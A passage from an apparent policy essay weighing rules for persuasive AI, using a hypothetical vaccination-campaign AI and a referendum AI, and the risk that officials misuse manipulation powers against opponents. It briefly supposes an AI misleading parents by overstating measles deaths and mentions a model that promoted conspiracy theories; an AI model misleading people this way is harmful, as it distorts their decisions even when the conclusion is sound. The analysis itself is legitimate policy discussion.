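| Equal access | The rival campaign gets the same AI | Vaccine opponents get the same AI |
| Ceiling on persuasiveness | Banned | Banned |

The ceiling gives the worst result because it would stop the AI for being effective. The speed cap, which would make parents read more slowly, is milder, but if vaccinations fell by the same 30% as the shift in opinion, 600 children would go unvaccinated.

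A rule requiring the AI's argument to be truthful as a whole would do the most to improve the AI. Officials frightened by a measles outbreak may be tempted to have it emphasize deaths and say little about the vaccine's side effects. Researchers could ask parents afterwards how likely they thought each was. If parents believed that measles kills one infected child in ten, when in rich countries it kills one to three in a thousand, the AI would have misled them even though the facts support vaccination.

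A duty of loyalty would be harmless for most families. It would require the AI to tell the parents of a child with a severely weakened immune system to avoid the measles vaccine, which contains live virus, whereas the ban on tailoring could prevent the AI from taking the child's condition into account. But a strict duty of loyalty would cause problems in a town where 97% of children are already vaccinated. An unvaccinated child there is unlikely to be exposed to measles, so much of the benefit of one more vaccination goes to other people, including babies too young to be vaccinated. The AI could honestly appeal to a parent's concern for those babies, but it could not claim to be serving only the parent.

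Equal access would give groups that oppose vaccination the same model. An instruction to be accurate would hinder them, as it did the model that promoted conspiracy theories. They could still use the AI to list real but very rare vaccine injuries, one after another.

A legislature could exempt public health messages, but in the United States the law would then depend on the subject of the speech, and courts would likely apply strict scrutiny. An exemption for only the government's own messages might survive more easily, but a charity that made the same true arguments for vaccination would then be breaking the law.

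Anyone who would stop the referendum AI but allow the vaccination AI has to explain the difference, because both use the same method. One difference is that a referendum is meant to record what the public thinks, and a health campaign is not. If the most persuasive speaker can largely determine the count, the vote has lost some of its purpose even if no voter has been wronged. This supports special rules for the weeks before a vote, but not a general limit on persuasive machines. It may also be true that the evidence favours vaccination and does not settle the referendum, but that difference concerns the campaigns' conclusions rather than their persuasive power, which the rule was supposed to address.

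### In the hands of the people in power

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, although extensive research has found no link between the two. If the agency had been enforcing a duty of truthfulness for AI, it could have declared the vaccination AI misleading for repeating what the agency had said for years. Critics of these rules fear most that a power created to stop manipulators will pass to officials who use it against their opponents.

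China's rules on AI companions combine protection from manipulation with political censorship. According to Latham & Watkins, the article that bans emotional manipulation also bans inciting subversion, spreading rumours and violating "socialist core values". The Ministry of Public Security is among the authorities that enforce the rules. China censored political speech long before it regulated AI companions, so the manipulation ban did not cause the censorship. But a Chinese company that builds filters for manipulation must also build them for banned political speech, and an official who thinks that dissidents manipulate people would see no reason to separate the two.

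A legislature in a democracy could create a similar opportunity by accident. Only the attorney general, who is chosen in a partisan election, can sue under Texas's AI act. After a single complaint through a website, the attorney general can demand information from a company, including a description of its system's outputs and any measures it uses to judge performance. The act's manipulation clause now covers only self-harm, harm to others and crime, which leaves little room for partisan abuse. If Texas extended that clause to the manipulation of voters, an attorney general could send such a demand to the other party's campaign three weeks before an election. The 60-day period for fixing violations would do little to protect the campaign, because the demand would already have taken up its time and given its opponents bad publicity to use against it.

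Defenders of regulation reply that a rule can leave officials little to decide. An official can check a word limit by counting words over a set time, without having to decide what counts as manipulation. This is a good reason to prefer the speed cap to a broad right, but an official could still choose to inspect only one side. A law could require the same inspection of every campaign, or let any campaign take a rival to court. The French law offers some protection against bias by giving the decision to a judge, but judges can be partisan too, and they would struggle to assess half a million conversations in 48 hours.

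Another reply is that doing nothing also favours some people, because it leaves persuasive power with the companies that build the best models, the campaigns they choose to serve, and incumbents who can put an AI in front of everyone who files a tax return. That is true, and it is a reason to prefer remedies that spread the power around, such as equal access, or a rule that makes campaigns publish their AI's instructions and main claims so that opponents can answer arguments made in private. A hostile official could do far less damage with either of these than with the power to switch off a campaign's AI.

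Legislatures could also start by regulating the government's own AI systems. If the health department used an AI to talk to parents about vaccines, a law could require it to publish the AI's instructions, test what parents believed afterwards and release the results. This would give nobody power over the opposition, and it would apply to whichever party held office, including one that wanted to use the AI to argue against vaccines.

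Courts could reduce the danger further by imposing penalties only after the vote, when silencing a campaign no longer helps anyone win. But a campaign that expected to win might treat the fine as a cost of winning, and the voters would already have decided.
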